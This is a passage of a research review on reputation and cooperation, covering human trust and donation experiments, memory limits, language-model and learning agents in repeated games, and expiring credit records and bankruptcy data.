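Players in the Madrid experiment had to treat all their neighbours alike in each round. But outside the laboratory, Bob may deal honestly with Alice after cheating other people. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) examined how people weigh a partner's behaviour towards them and his behaviour towards others.

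They ran two studies with students in Santa Barbara, 93 in the first and 119 in the second. Each student played a two-round trust game with each of four partners, who were really computer scripts. In the first round, the student could trust the partner with money, and the partner then shared the gains fairly or kept most of them. A student whose partner had been unfair could pay to reduce the partner's earnings. In the second round, the roles reversed. The partner always trusted the student, who decided whether to share.

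In the first study, students saw beforehand the partner's supposed answers to four questions about whether he would cheat if nobody could find out. In the second, they saw two of the partner's choices in earlier prisoner's dilemmas, one towards the student and one towards somebody else.

Krasnow and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 8 would raise a 50% chance of cooperating to 89%.

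| Decision and evidence about the partner | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in round one: treatment of others | 1.63 | 1.04 |
| Trust in round one: earlier treatment of the student | – | 2.77 |
| Sharing in round two: treatment of others | 1.04 | 0.57 |
| Sharing in round two: earlier treatment of the student | – | 1.09 |
| Sharing in round two: treatment of the student in round one | 11.12 | 8.00 |

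Students used a partner's reputation with others when they had no better information. Once they knew how the partner had treated them, they ignored his reputation, and after the first round of the trust game they also ignored his earlier treatment of them. Students even shared somewhat less with partners who had treated others well (a ratio of 0.57), which neither theory under test had predicted.

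The large odds ratios don't measure the effect of recency alone. The latest treatment was more recent than the older evidence, but it had also happened in the same game, and the student had just gained or lost money from it. The answers in the first study were also only about hypothetical cheating.

One unfair act did not always end cooperation. Students who had paid to punish an unfair partner were as likely to share with him in the second round as with a partner who had been fair. Those who had not punished him were much less likely to share. Krasnow and colleagues interpret the punishment as a way for people who meant to continue the relationship to bargain for better treatment.

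In *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, de Melo, Terada and Santos (2021) found that older reputation had a more lasting effect. They had 711 participants play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a script with an animated face. Before the game, participants were told that the other player's reputation, supposedly based on questionnaires, was good, bad or unknown. The script then followed either a generous or an exploitative strategy.

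Participants cooperated less with players who started with a bad reputation. The effect was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.016, compared with 0.183 for the script's strategy. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for, after setting aside variation due to the other factors. These figures describe average cooperation over all 20 rounds, including the first, when participants knew only the other player's reputation, so they don't show that reputation still affected choices at the end.

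Participants' opinions at the end are better evidence that the effect of the starting reputation lasted. When de Melo and colleagues asked how likely the other player was to cooperate, the starting reputation still influenced the answers (partial eta squared of 0.067), though less than the other player's strategy did (0.185). The smaller Santa Barbara studies could also have missed a small effect on choices.

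Participants treated players with an unknown reputation much like those with a good one. If people generally do this, a person whose bad entries have expired gains a lot from a blank record.

### Who asks why somebody refused?

The standing rule requires people to excuse those who refuse to help a bad recipient. In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), donors could look for such excuses themselves. The 160 participants, in the Netherlands, played 100 rounds of a one-sided donation game in groups of ten. Helping took 200 points from the donor and gave the recipient 250, so c/b was 0.8.

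Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions in random order, so they could not favour the most recent. In twelve of the sixteen groups, they could also click on one of the three to see what the recipient had known when he made it, namely the last three decisions of the person he had helped or refused. This second-order information was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

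Donors asked mostly about refusals, which were the subject of 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it wasn't. They asked most often about recipients with mixed records, where the three decisions alone were inconclusive.

What donors learned by asking strongly affected whether they helped. Swakman and colleagues estimated that the odds of receiving help were about 16 times higher for a recipient who had refused someone who had refused three times than for one who had refused someone who had given three times. When donors asked about a gift instead, the odds were about 2.8 times higher if it had gone to someone who had given three times rather than someone who had given nothing. These estimates describe only the donors who chose to ask, who were probably the most inclined to use the answer.

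Many participants never used context. The most common type responded only to the recipient's own decisions, helping 4% of those who had refused three times and 81% of those who had given three times. A substantial minority also responded to context, all but one of them when judging refusals. Average helping was 60.0% with free context, 51.3% with costly context and 47.6% with none, but these differences were not statistically significant. With free context, however, helping held steady until the last rounds, while it declined in the other groups.

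Charging 5 points for context discouraged most requests, even though this was only a fortieth of what a donor gave up by helping. The published shares and totals imply that donors asked for context before roughly half of their decisions when it was free and about a tenth when they had to pay. A donor interested only in money would never have paid, because nothing he learned about the recipient could make helping more profitable. So some people do pay to treat others as they deserve, which Awaya's theory of costly records doesn't allow for. But a community could not count on most people doing so.

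The donors in this experiment saw the recipient's own decisions for free and paid only for the context. The results therefore don't show how many people would pay to see any history at all, as players had to in *Know Thy Neighbor*.

### How many people use context, and how

About a third of people seem to use second-order information. Gong and Yang (2019), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, ran a prisoner's dilemma with random partners and optional histories, and classified 31.7% of participants' behaviour as based on higher-order information. Cooperation improved significantly less when only first-order information was available. Participants also learned with experience to use a score based on a rule like stern judging.

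But people can use context without excusing justified refusals. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019), 168 participants in Göttingen played 11 rounds in groups of 12, and nobody met the same person twice. Giving was worth 25 units to the recipient and cost the donor 5 units in half of the groups and 10 in the other half. From the third round on, participants saw the other person's last action and what that person's partner had done one round earlier.

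In the fifth and eleventh rounds, participants stated what they would do for each of the four possible records. Their answers reveal each person's whole rule, including how they would treat people they did not meet. The table shows how many participants gave each rule in the eleventh round, out of 84 at each cost.

| Whom the participant would refuse | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23 | 25 |
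| Anyone who had refused | 21 | 25 |
| Only those who had refused a giver | 11 | 5 |
| Only those who had refused a refuser | 13 | 6 |
| Everybody | 6 | 12 |
| Some other combination | 10 | 11 |

Counting some of the combinations in the last row, 54 of the 168 rules (32%) depended on context, which is close to Gong and Yang's figure. But only 17 of the 54 were more lenient towards a justified refusal than an unjustified one, while 23 were less lenient. Overall, participants were no more willing to help after a justified refusal, since 67 would have helped someone who had refused a refuser and 73 would have helped someone who had refused a giver.

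Gaudeul and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. Their evolutionary model predicts that the first four rules in the table can coexist, and about three quarters of participants used one of these four, out of 16 possible rules. They consider the third, which resembles standing, particularly important. In their model, the fourth rule also helps to deter defectors and should become more common as giving becomes more expensive, but fewer participants used it at the higher cost. The most common rules, helping everybody and refusing anyone who had refused, need no second-order information.

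Tateishi and Imada asked 604 Japanese participants to read 16 short scenarios and rate each donor from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Participants made no decisions about real money. The recipients had given in either all of their last five rounds as donors (good recipients) or none of them (bad recipients). Donors who refused a good recipient scored 16.08 points lower than those who refused a bad one. Donors who gave to a good recipient scored only 4.08 points higher than those who gave to a bad one.

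Participants were also told which of two artificial groups the donor and recipient belonged to. When a donor gave, the recipient's reputation mattered about six points more if both belonged to the participant's own group than if both belonged to the other group. This difference did not appear when a donor refused, so people considered the context of refusals in both groups.

Participants said they were more willing to give to a donor who had refused a good recipient than to one who had refused a bad recipient, although they had rated the first donor lower. No money depended on their answers. Tateishi and Imada had not expected this result, and suggest that Japanese participants may dislike people who are extremely generous, such as a recipient who gave five times out of five. But the same participants were also more willing to reward donors who had helped such a recipient, which doesn't fit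 that explanation well.

These mixed results are typical. Tateishi and Imada's review includes a 2001 experiment by Manfred Milinski and co-authors in which donors treated defectors the same way with and without second-order information. In a 2009 experiment by Aljaž Ule and co-authors, donors could buy second-order information at a small price, and about twice as many relied on first-order information alone as used both kinds.

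The amount of context may explain some of the disagreement. Participants in Göttingen saw only one past action by the person who had been refused, and one refusal is weak evidence of a bad character. Swakman and colleagues' donors could see three such actions, and Tateishi and Imada's participants learned about five. An excuse may be convincing only if the record shows that the person refused was uncooperative. Nobody has tested this by varying only the length of the context. Swakman and colleagues' donors had also chosen to look for an excuse, while participants in Göttingen saw the context whether or not it interested them.

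### Seeing a record and remembering one

In all these experiments, a screen showed the record at the moment of decision. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present their study, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, as one of working memory, but they too varied what the screen showed, so players did not need to remember anything. They had 368 students in groups of eight play 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which g and l were both 1. The computer drew new anonymous pairs each round. It showed each player what the two of them had done in their last zero, one, two, three or four rounds together, and nothing about how either had treated others.

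Cooperation fell to about 10% when no record of past behaviour was shown, but eventually rose above 50% with a record of any length tested. Over the last 70 rounds, it was highest, at about 60%, when the record showed two rounds. This was significantly higher than with no record or a four-round record, but Ma and colleagues report no significant difference from one or three rounds. Their evidence that two rounds is best is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

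Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer run of mutual cooperation made players less likely to defect without provocation. In the model they fitted to the results, this chance falls from 30% with one round visible to 9% with two and under 1% with four. But players reacted more strongly to an extra defection in the record than to an extra act of cooperation, and a longer history keeps old defections in view. Pairs who had only defected were also slower to try cooperation again when they could see more than one round. The model reproduces the peak, but Ma and colleagues chose its two parameters to match the same cooperation rates it was meant to explain.

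People who rely on their own memory face a harder task. According to Ma and colleagues, working memory holds about four to seven items. Five actions by one partner might fit, but a player in Madrid with 15 neighbours and a window of three would have had to remember 45 actions. Even one action per neighbour would have been too many. Memories also interfere with one another. If Bob cheated last month and dealt honestly yesterday, Alice may recall the wrong occasion when she sees him.

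Researchers have tested these limits by giving players a second task. In 1998 Milinski and Claus Wedekind had people play a prisoner's dilemma while searching for matching pairs among 32 cards, and the extra task impaired their strategic play. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) reports three experiments that tested why. Players used strategies less well when the second task required them to keep updating what they held in memory, but not when they only had to hold on to it.

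To remember a partner's last three actions, a player has to add the newest and drop the oldest after every encounter, whereas a fixed impression of someone as honest or dishonest needs no such updating. People without written records may therefore find it easier to remember a general impression of a partner than the partner's most recent actions.

Having a second task to do does not always reduce cooperation. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016) found no effect in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation*. The same researchers later used a game in which players could also punish, in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021). Participants who had to classify a continuous series of tones cooperated and punished less than those with no second task. That result concerns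 attention in general and doesn't show that the participants had forgotten what their partners did.

The 2016 experiment also tested what people remember about their partners, some of whom had trustworthy-looking faces. Afterwards, participants had to recognise the faces and say who had cheated. They remembered cheating better when the partner had looked trustworthy, which made the cheating a surprise. When they could not remember, they tended to guess that trustworthy-looking partners had cooperated.

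Cooperation can survive even if people often forget what others did. If Alice forgets what Bob did and has to guess, his last action affects her choice no more than if she had never heard of it. So, as under image scoring, when b = 3 and c = 1 it is in Bob's interest to be honest if she remembers at least a third of the time, or at least two thirds of the time if he values the next round only half as much as this one.

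How Alice guesses doesn't change these limits, but it determines who suffers when she forgets. If she assumes the worst, she refuses an honest partner whenever she forgets, and he may retaliate. If she judges by faces, she accepts honest partners who look trustworthy, but also cheats who look equally honest.

Memory alone can still be enough in a small group, as it was for the participants in Bergen who formed lasting partnerships without notes. Someone who stays with a good partner only has to remember that partner's history.

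## Experiments with artificial agents given short histories

Researchers who compared several window lengths with human players showed them at most four or five past rounds. With computer programs as players, researchers can show up to 80 past rounds, run a game for hundreds of rounds, and replace a real history with an invented one. Some of these programs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which receive the rules and the history as text. Others are reinforcement learners, which start with no strategy and learn by trial and error from the points they earn.

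### Windows from 0 to 80 rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested the widest range. They had seven openly available language models play four games for 500 rounds each. Two or three copies of the same model played together throughout and could not leave, so the experiment tested direct reciprocity without partner choice. Before each round, the players saw everyone's actions and payoffs from the last m rounds (second-order information). The instructions stated that there was a 99% chance of another round.

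One game was a prisoner's dilemma with g and l both 1. In the public goods game, three players each kept a point or put it into a pool, which grew by half before they split it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and both received the lower claim. If the claims differed, the player who claimed less gained 2 more points and the other lost 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. The fourth was a trust game in which both players chose at the same time.

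The table shows average cooperation across the seven models, calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures for each model.

| Window (m) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 73% | 63% | 51% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% | 74% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 76% | 68% | 55% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 52% |
| 10 | 88% | 63% | 59% | 40% |
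| 20 | 87% | 58% | 60% | 33% |
| 40 | 86% | 55% | 46% | 26% |
| 80 | 87% | 51% | 39% | 23% |

All of the gain in cooperation came from the first one or two rounds of history. Beyond two rounds, average cooperation fell in every game, though only modestly in the prisoner's dilemma.

The averages hide large differences between models. Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as declining with longer windows. They classify the other 10 as stable, with cooperation of at least 95% at every window length, but their figures only roughly support this. The stable combinations reliably reach 95% only with windows of two or more, and one of them falls to 90% at a window of ten.

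All seven models cooperated less with longer histories in at least one game, but only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B did so in all four. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with any window from 1 to 80 rounds, but its cooperation in the trust game fell from 93% with a window of two to 7% with a window of 80. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma once they had any history. Most of the average decline in that game came from GPT-OSS-20B, whose cooperation fell from 92% with two rounds of history to 36% with five and 21% with 80.

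Liu and colleagues write that the declining models usually cooperated most with a window of five rounds or less, most often two. In their results, however, the best window was most often one round, which their main chart leaves out. One round was best in nine of the 18 declining combinations, two rounds in four, three in two, five in two and ten in one. But a window of one sometimes failed completely. Gemma-3-12B never contributed in the public goods game with one round of history, but contributed 74% of the time with two. Such failures explain why two rounds did best on average in three of the four games. Ma and colleagues' human participants also did best with two rounds, though not by a clear margin.

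### Do old defections block recovery?

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and a long window keeps both in view for many rounds. The models tend to continue the pattern they see, which adds more defections to the record. With a short window, a few cooperative rounds are enough to push the defections out of view. This is the same trade-off between deterrence and forgiveness, except that here a longer window slowed recovery and often added no deterrence to compensate.

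To test this, they still displayed 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the results with those for an ordinary two-round window.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
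| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

The amount of text was the same in the first and last columns, so length alone cannot have caused the collapse. For every model, cooperation was also higher in the last column than in the middle one, so hiding old defections explains only part of the recovery. The false record of cooperation explains the rest. A long history can support cooperation if most of the behaviour it records is cooperative.

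In a second test, a player with a window of two met a copy of the same model with a window of 80. In the trust game, the player with the long window cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less in all five models tested. Results in the public goods game varied more between models. In groups of three GPT-OSS-20B players, the two with long windows cooperated 5% of the time and the one with a short window 38%. For Llama-4-Scout-17B the gap was under one point, and mixed groups cooperated more than groups in which everyone had a short window.

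The models normally wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation less when the models gave only their choice, and suggest that written reasoning gives past defections more weight. For each model, their example is the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation most. For Llama-3.3-70B this was the trust game, where cooperation at a window of 80 was 7% with reasoning and 100% without. Across all 28 combinations at that length, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. In most cases the effect was much smaller than in their examples.

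Finally, they trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 pieces of reasoning about the public goods game, chosen for their attention to long-term benefits. With a window of 80, its cooperation rose to at least 96% in all four games, three of which were not in the training material. This is weaker evidence about memory than it looks, because the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Of the reasoning that passed the filter for a long-term outlook, 98% ended in cooperation, and training also greatly increased the model's cooperation with a window of two.

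### Language models that meet strangers

An earlier experiment with changing partners varied the context of a single past action. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a donation game in which each unit given was worth two to the recipient. No two agents met twice. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations.

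Donors saw a trace of up to three steps: the recipient's last donation, the previous donation of the agent who had received it, and one step further back. Only the first step showed the recipient's own behaviour, so the window on the recipient was m = 1, and the later steps added second-order information. Vallinder and Hughes kept the trace short partly because the models they tried could not use a full history.

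Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations in three of five runs. In those runs the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o agents gave less over time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable improvement. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the trace to the recipient's last donation, the rise in generosity was weaker for Claude and vanished for Gemini. The longer trace may have helped donors excuse justified refusals, or may just have shown them how generous the group was.

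Generosity may have risen because new agents tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they had read, regardless of which agents survived. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that generous strategies earned more. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes this weakness and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to check for it.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, most of them newer, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. With no history and no future rounds, all but the oldest almost always defected. When the same players kept meeting and saw the last three rounds, they achieved an average of 59% of the possible gain from cooperation across four games. When partners changed every round and players saw the new partner's last three rounds, the average was 32%. It was 23% when they also saw the histories of that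 partner's earlier partners, though the margins of error for 32% and 23% overlap. The extra context apparently didn't help these agents, although more context did help those in the 2024 experiment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also compared history windows of two, three and four rounds. With changing partners, cooperation was higher with shorter windows, while with a fixed partner the length made little difference. But with changing partners, cooperation was also higher when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what deterrence predicts. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history, so a player in such a group has little reason to earn a good record.

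### Learners that choose their partners

None of those agents could choose a partner, but the reinforcement learners in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) could. They played the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff. In each round, every learner saw the last action of all the others (m = 1, first-order information) and picked one to play with, which could not refuse.

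When the program paired learners at random, they soon learned to defect and never stopped. When learners could choose their partners, they also defected at first, then learned to pick partners who had just cooperated and defect against them. This exploitation declined only after about 5,000 episodes of training, when the learners being picked began to defect against partners whose last action was a defection. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome after about 10,000 episodes and was well established by 15,000, when most learners played tit-for-tat.

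Punishing a cheat still put a learner at a disadvantage in these experiments, even with partner choice, because a learner could not turn away a cheat who picked it. If it defected against the cheat, others saw that defection as its last action and were less likely to pick it in the next round. Learners who always cooperated avoided this loss and at one stage earned the most, while others punished the cheats.

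According to *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), later work has confirmed that partner choice helps such learners to cooperate. The most useful follow-up on the window is *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026). In that study, 32 learners played a game with b five times c and chose partners after seeing each candidate's last one, five or ten actions. The final level of mutual cooperation did not differ significantly between the three windows, but cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds at m = 1 and took about 100,000 to reach its peak at m = 5 and m = 10.

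Son and colleagues attribute the delay to cheats using longer records to find partners who won't retaliate. Suppose Alice defects only on cheats, and Carol never defects. If both cooperated last time, a record of one action makes them look the same, and a cheat who picks one of them risks retaliation. A record of ten actions will probably include some of Alice's defections but none by Carol, so the cheat can pick Carol. Exploitation remains profitable until most agents like Carol have learned to retaliate.

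Showing learners their partners' identities reduced mutual cooperation when they could see only one past action (m = 1). Mutual cooperation then ended below 30%, compared with more than 50% at m = 5 and m = 10, where showing identities made no significant difference. A defector only had to learn to exploit the one partner it picked, while a popular cooperator had to learn to defend itself against several defectors separately. When learners could see more past actions, they relied less on identity and more on behaviour.

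The research on people lacks a comparison that varies both the window and the freedom to choose partners. These experiments come close to providing one, but Son and colleagues tested random pairing only with a window of one. Under those conditions, most runs ended in mutual defection when the learners had many possible partners. The experiment does not show whether longer windows would have prevented this.

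### What carries over to people

The argument about Alice and Carol should apply to people, since it depends on what can be learned from a record and not on who reads it. The warning that old defections can outlast the dispute that caused them should also apply. But both effects may differ in size among people, because the reinforcement learners needed thousands of episodes to discover retaliation, while people already know how to retaliate when they enter the laboratory.

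Experiments with language models have a different problem, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of these games. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which uses the same payoffs as the experiment in Madrid, calls the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognise. Tewolde and colleagues also hid the usual names. In both cases, a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

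Wording also matters. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the character given to the model, the description of the game and the format of its memory. It argues that researchers should check whether their results hold under such changes before drawing conclusions. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the history thoroughly but used essentially one set of instructions. Cooperation ranged from almost complete to almost none across their models, in the same game and with the same length of history.

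People also forget, whereas these models receive round 1 as clearly as round 80. The players in Madrid reacted more mildly to each defection when they could see more rounds, and they could drop a partner after a bad run, which Liu and colleagues' agents could not. The decline at windows of 20 or 80 is therefore a reason to test long histories on people, but it is poor evidence that long histories would make people cooperate less.

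## Records that expire or can be erased in credit and online markets

Outside the laboratory, many records last for a fixed time. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus, which collect and sell borrowers' histories, to delete a Chapter 7 bankruptcy after ten years. Chapter 7 debtors give up some assets and no longer owe most of their debts. Under Chapter 13, debtors repay part of what they owe over three to five years, and the bureaus voluntarily delete the bankruptcy after seven years. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, point out that the law does not require this earlier removal. However, Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), in *Community Enforcement of Trust*, an earlier version of their article on expiring records, mention both periods as examples of legal limits.

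Most other countries with credit bureaus also limit how long bad entries can stay on a record. Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi reported in 2015 that 90% of 113 such countries did so. In 2019, the usual limit was three years in Sweden and six in Britain and Canada. Countries may have changed their rules since then, and online platforms can change theirs at any time. In 2018, Amazon's summary of each seller's performance covered the past 12 months.

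All these windows are measured in time, so a bad entry disappears even if nobody deals with the person. Lenders and buyers see mostly first-order information, and they can refuse a deal without harming their own records. So refusing a cheat should be easy, but lenders may not want to keep refusing him for long enough.

### How exclusion unravels

Suppose Bob wants a loan from Alice. In Bhaskar and Thomas's model, lenders and borrowers meet at random and only once. If Alice lends and Bob repays, each gets 1. If he defaults, he gets 1 + g and she loses l. If she refuses to lend, both get 0. Occasionally a borrower who meant to repay can't, and later lenders can't tell this from a deliberate default. Only the borrower is tempted to cheat, so unlike in two-sided dilemmas with first-order records, it doesn't matter whether g is larger than l.

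Alice cares only about the profit on this loan, not about punishing Bob for defaulting on loans from other lenders, so she will refuse him only if she expects him to default again.

Let g = 0.5 and d = 0.6, and ignore accidental defaults for now. If Bob is shut out of credit for the next period, he loses 1 in that period, which is worth 0.6 today. This is more than the 0.5 he gains by defaulting, so even one period of exclusion would deter him. Suppose lenders see each borrower's last three periods (K = 3) and plan to refuse anyone with a visible default. If Bob defaults in period 10, under this plan he would get no loans in periods 11, 12 and 13.

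By period 13, his default is about to disappear whatever he does. The table compares him with Carol, who has a clean record.

| Borrower in period 13 | Record in period 14 after repaying | Record in period 14 after defaulting |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, who defaulted in period 10 | Clean | A default one period ago |
| Carol, who has not defaulted | Clean | A default one period ago |

Bob has the same reason to repay as Carol, so if lending to her is profitable, lending to him is too. Because Alice can also see how old his default is, she lends to him, and his exclusion shortens to two periods.

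In period 12, Bob knows that lenders will ignore his default one period later. If he gets a loan and repays it, they will treat him as they treat Carol, so he again has the same reason to repay as she does. Lenders will therefore lend to him in period 12 too. The same reasoning applies to period 11 and each earlier period, so he is never without credit. But if default has no consequences, Carol will default too, and nobody will lend to anyone. A longer window doesn't prevent this, because the same reasoning can be repeated for each added period.

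### Which equilibria the argument rules out

Some equilibria avoid this unravelling, but they are fragile. Suppose l = 3 and borrowers default a quarter of the time, whatever their records. Lenders then break even on every loan. Suppose also that they lend every time to people who have just repaid, and four times in nine to everyone else. With the values of g and d above, borrowers are then indifferent between repaying and defaulting, so nobody can gain by changing their behaviour.

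But both groups are equally likely to repay, so Alice has no reason to treat them differently. If her cost of raising money varied even slightly from day to day, she would ignore the record, lending on cheap days and refusing on expensive ones.

Bhaskar and Thomas therefore consider only purifiable equilibria. In a purifiable equilibrium, people behave almost as they would if small, private, random changes affected everyone's payoffs, and the difference disappears as those changes shrink to zero. This is less demanding than Clark and colleagues' requirement that everyone strictly prefer what the equilibrium prescribes, because it allows people to randomise in some cases.

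Under this condition, no lending survives if lenders see the full sequence of outcomes in the last K periods, however large K is. A one-period window fails whatever the record shows, because any default in it is about to disappear. In the example, one period of exclusion would deter Bob, but lenders who see only a one-period record will not impose it.

### Hiding the date of the default

Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is to tell lenders only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last K periods, not when. Lenders can then no longer pick out the borrowers whose defaults are about to drop off the record.

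Suppose K = 3 and lenders refuse everyone with a bad record. Each defaulter spends one period at each stage of exclusion, so a third of people with bad records are at each stage. The table shows what would happen if Alice broke the rule and lent to one of these people. A borrower repays if the future benefit of repaying is greater than 0.5.

| When the borrower defaulted | Exclusion still to come if he repays | Exclusion still to come if he defaults | Benefit of repaying, in today's terms | Would he repay? |
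|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three periods ago | None | Three periods | 1.18 | Yes |
| Two periods ago | One period | Three periods | 0.58 | Yes |
| One period ago | Two periods | Three periods | 0.22 | No |

Recent defaulters have the most exclusion ahead of them, so they lose little by defaulting again. Only two thirds of people with bad records would repay. If l = 3, Alice would lose a third of a point on average by lending to someone with a bad record. She therefore refuses them all, which makes the threat of exclusion credible.

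If l is only 1, Alice would gain a third of a point on average, and the rule would break down again. A longer window can solve this. With K = 5, only the two in five borrowers who defaulted four or five periods ago would repay, so Alice would lose 0.2 points on average. The window must therefore be five periods long to restrain lenders, although one period of exclusion would be enough to restrain borrowers.

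The extra length harms people who default by accident. If 2% of loans to honest borrowers end in default, about 6% of borrowers have a bad record at any time with K = 3, and about 9% with K = 5.

Bhaskar and Thomas also find that the window can stay short if lenders sometimes lend to people with bad records. Some of these borrowers default again and restart their exclusion, so recent defaulters make up more of the group and lending to them becomes less attractive. Borrowers do well under this arrangement, but lenders may not, because more borrowers end up with bad records.

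### Building a reputation in order to exploit it

Expiring records create a different problem if some sellers are reliably honest and others can imitate them. Liu and Skrzypacz, in *Limited Records and Reputation*, study a seller who meets a series of buyers, each of whom sees only the seller's behaviour over the last K periods. Buyers think there is a small chance that he always provides high quality. An ordinary seller gains more by cheating when buyers trust him enough to buy a lot, so he first builds a reputation and then exploits it.

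Suppose K = 3 and the seller cheats in period 10. He sells honestly for the next three periods, so in period 14 buyers see a perfect record. Another honest sale would not improve it, so this is his best time to cheat. In the simplest version of the cycle, he cheats once every four periods.

Buyers in periods 11 to 13 can see that the seller has cheated, so they know he is not one of the reliably honest sellers. They still trust him more and more, because they understand that he is working towards a clean record. The buyers who lose are those who arrive after the bad entry has disappeared.

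A limited record can sustain a seller's reputation for longer than a permanent one. When buyers see every past outcome and outcomes are noisy, they eventually learn what kind of seller he is, and his reputation stops influencing his behaviour. *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) shows that a rating with a limited number of grades can prevent this. Buyers see the current grade but not the history behind it, so they never become certain about the seller, and he always has a reputation worth protecting. Some such rating systems make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off.

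The best window may also differ for good and bad entries. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's *Memory and Markets*, sellers' quality changes over time. If the average seller is poor, permanent records eventually stop all trade, because a seller who turns bad loses his customers and no buyer finds out if he later improves. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo conclude that the best system deletes good entries quickly and keeps bad ones for a long but limited time. Deleting good entries quickly prevents a seller from relying for long on what he did when his quality was higher.

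### When people can erase their own entries

In all these models, someone other than the person being recorded decides when an entry disappears. But online sellers sometimes pay customers to remove bad reviews. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* cites a 2015 study by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who found that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although far more customers were dissatisfied.

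Harry Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* proves that people who can erase entries will almost never cooperate if they live long enough. They can always erase their latest entry and start the next round with the record they have now. Their prospects therefore never get worse, so they have a reason to cooperate only if it improves their prospects.

There is a limit to how much they can improve. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose Bob weights each round nine tenths as much as the one before. His future can be worth at most 30, the value of receiving 3 in every round forever, and at least 0, because he can always refuse to give. Each gift costs him 1 now, so it must raise the value of his future from the next round on by at least 1.11. He therefore has reason to give at most 27 times in his life, which is less than 3% of the rounds if he lives for a thousand.

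With shorter lives, some cooperation is possible if g is greater than l, the opposite of what most models with first-order records require. In Pei's equilibrium, anyone with one cooperative act on record defects on everyone, and newcomers cooperate with them to earn the same treatment from later newcomers. When lives are long, too many people already have such a record, and there are too few newcomers to make earning one worthwhile.

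Adding false good entries to a record does less damage than erasing entries if the true entries are accurate. People can then refuse anyone whose record contains a defection, however many false good entries have been added. But if honest behaviour is sometimes recorded as cheating, adding false entries undermines cooperation among long-lived players just as erasing entries does.

### What happens when a bankruptcy disappears

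US credit reports provide the best field data on expiring records, because when a bankruptcy disappears depends on when the person filed, not on how they have behaved since. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) followed about 44,000 people with Chapter 7 bankruptcies on their reports in July 1994. He compared how their credit changed in the tenth year, when the bankruptcy disappeared, with how it changed in other years.

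The effect was large for people who otherwise had good records. Those with credit scores between the 40th and 50th percentiles moved ahead of another 19% of the population. For those between the 33rd and 50th percentiles, credit card limits rose by about $1,800 more than in an ordinary year. People with low scores gained little or nothing, since their reports contained plenty of other negative information.

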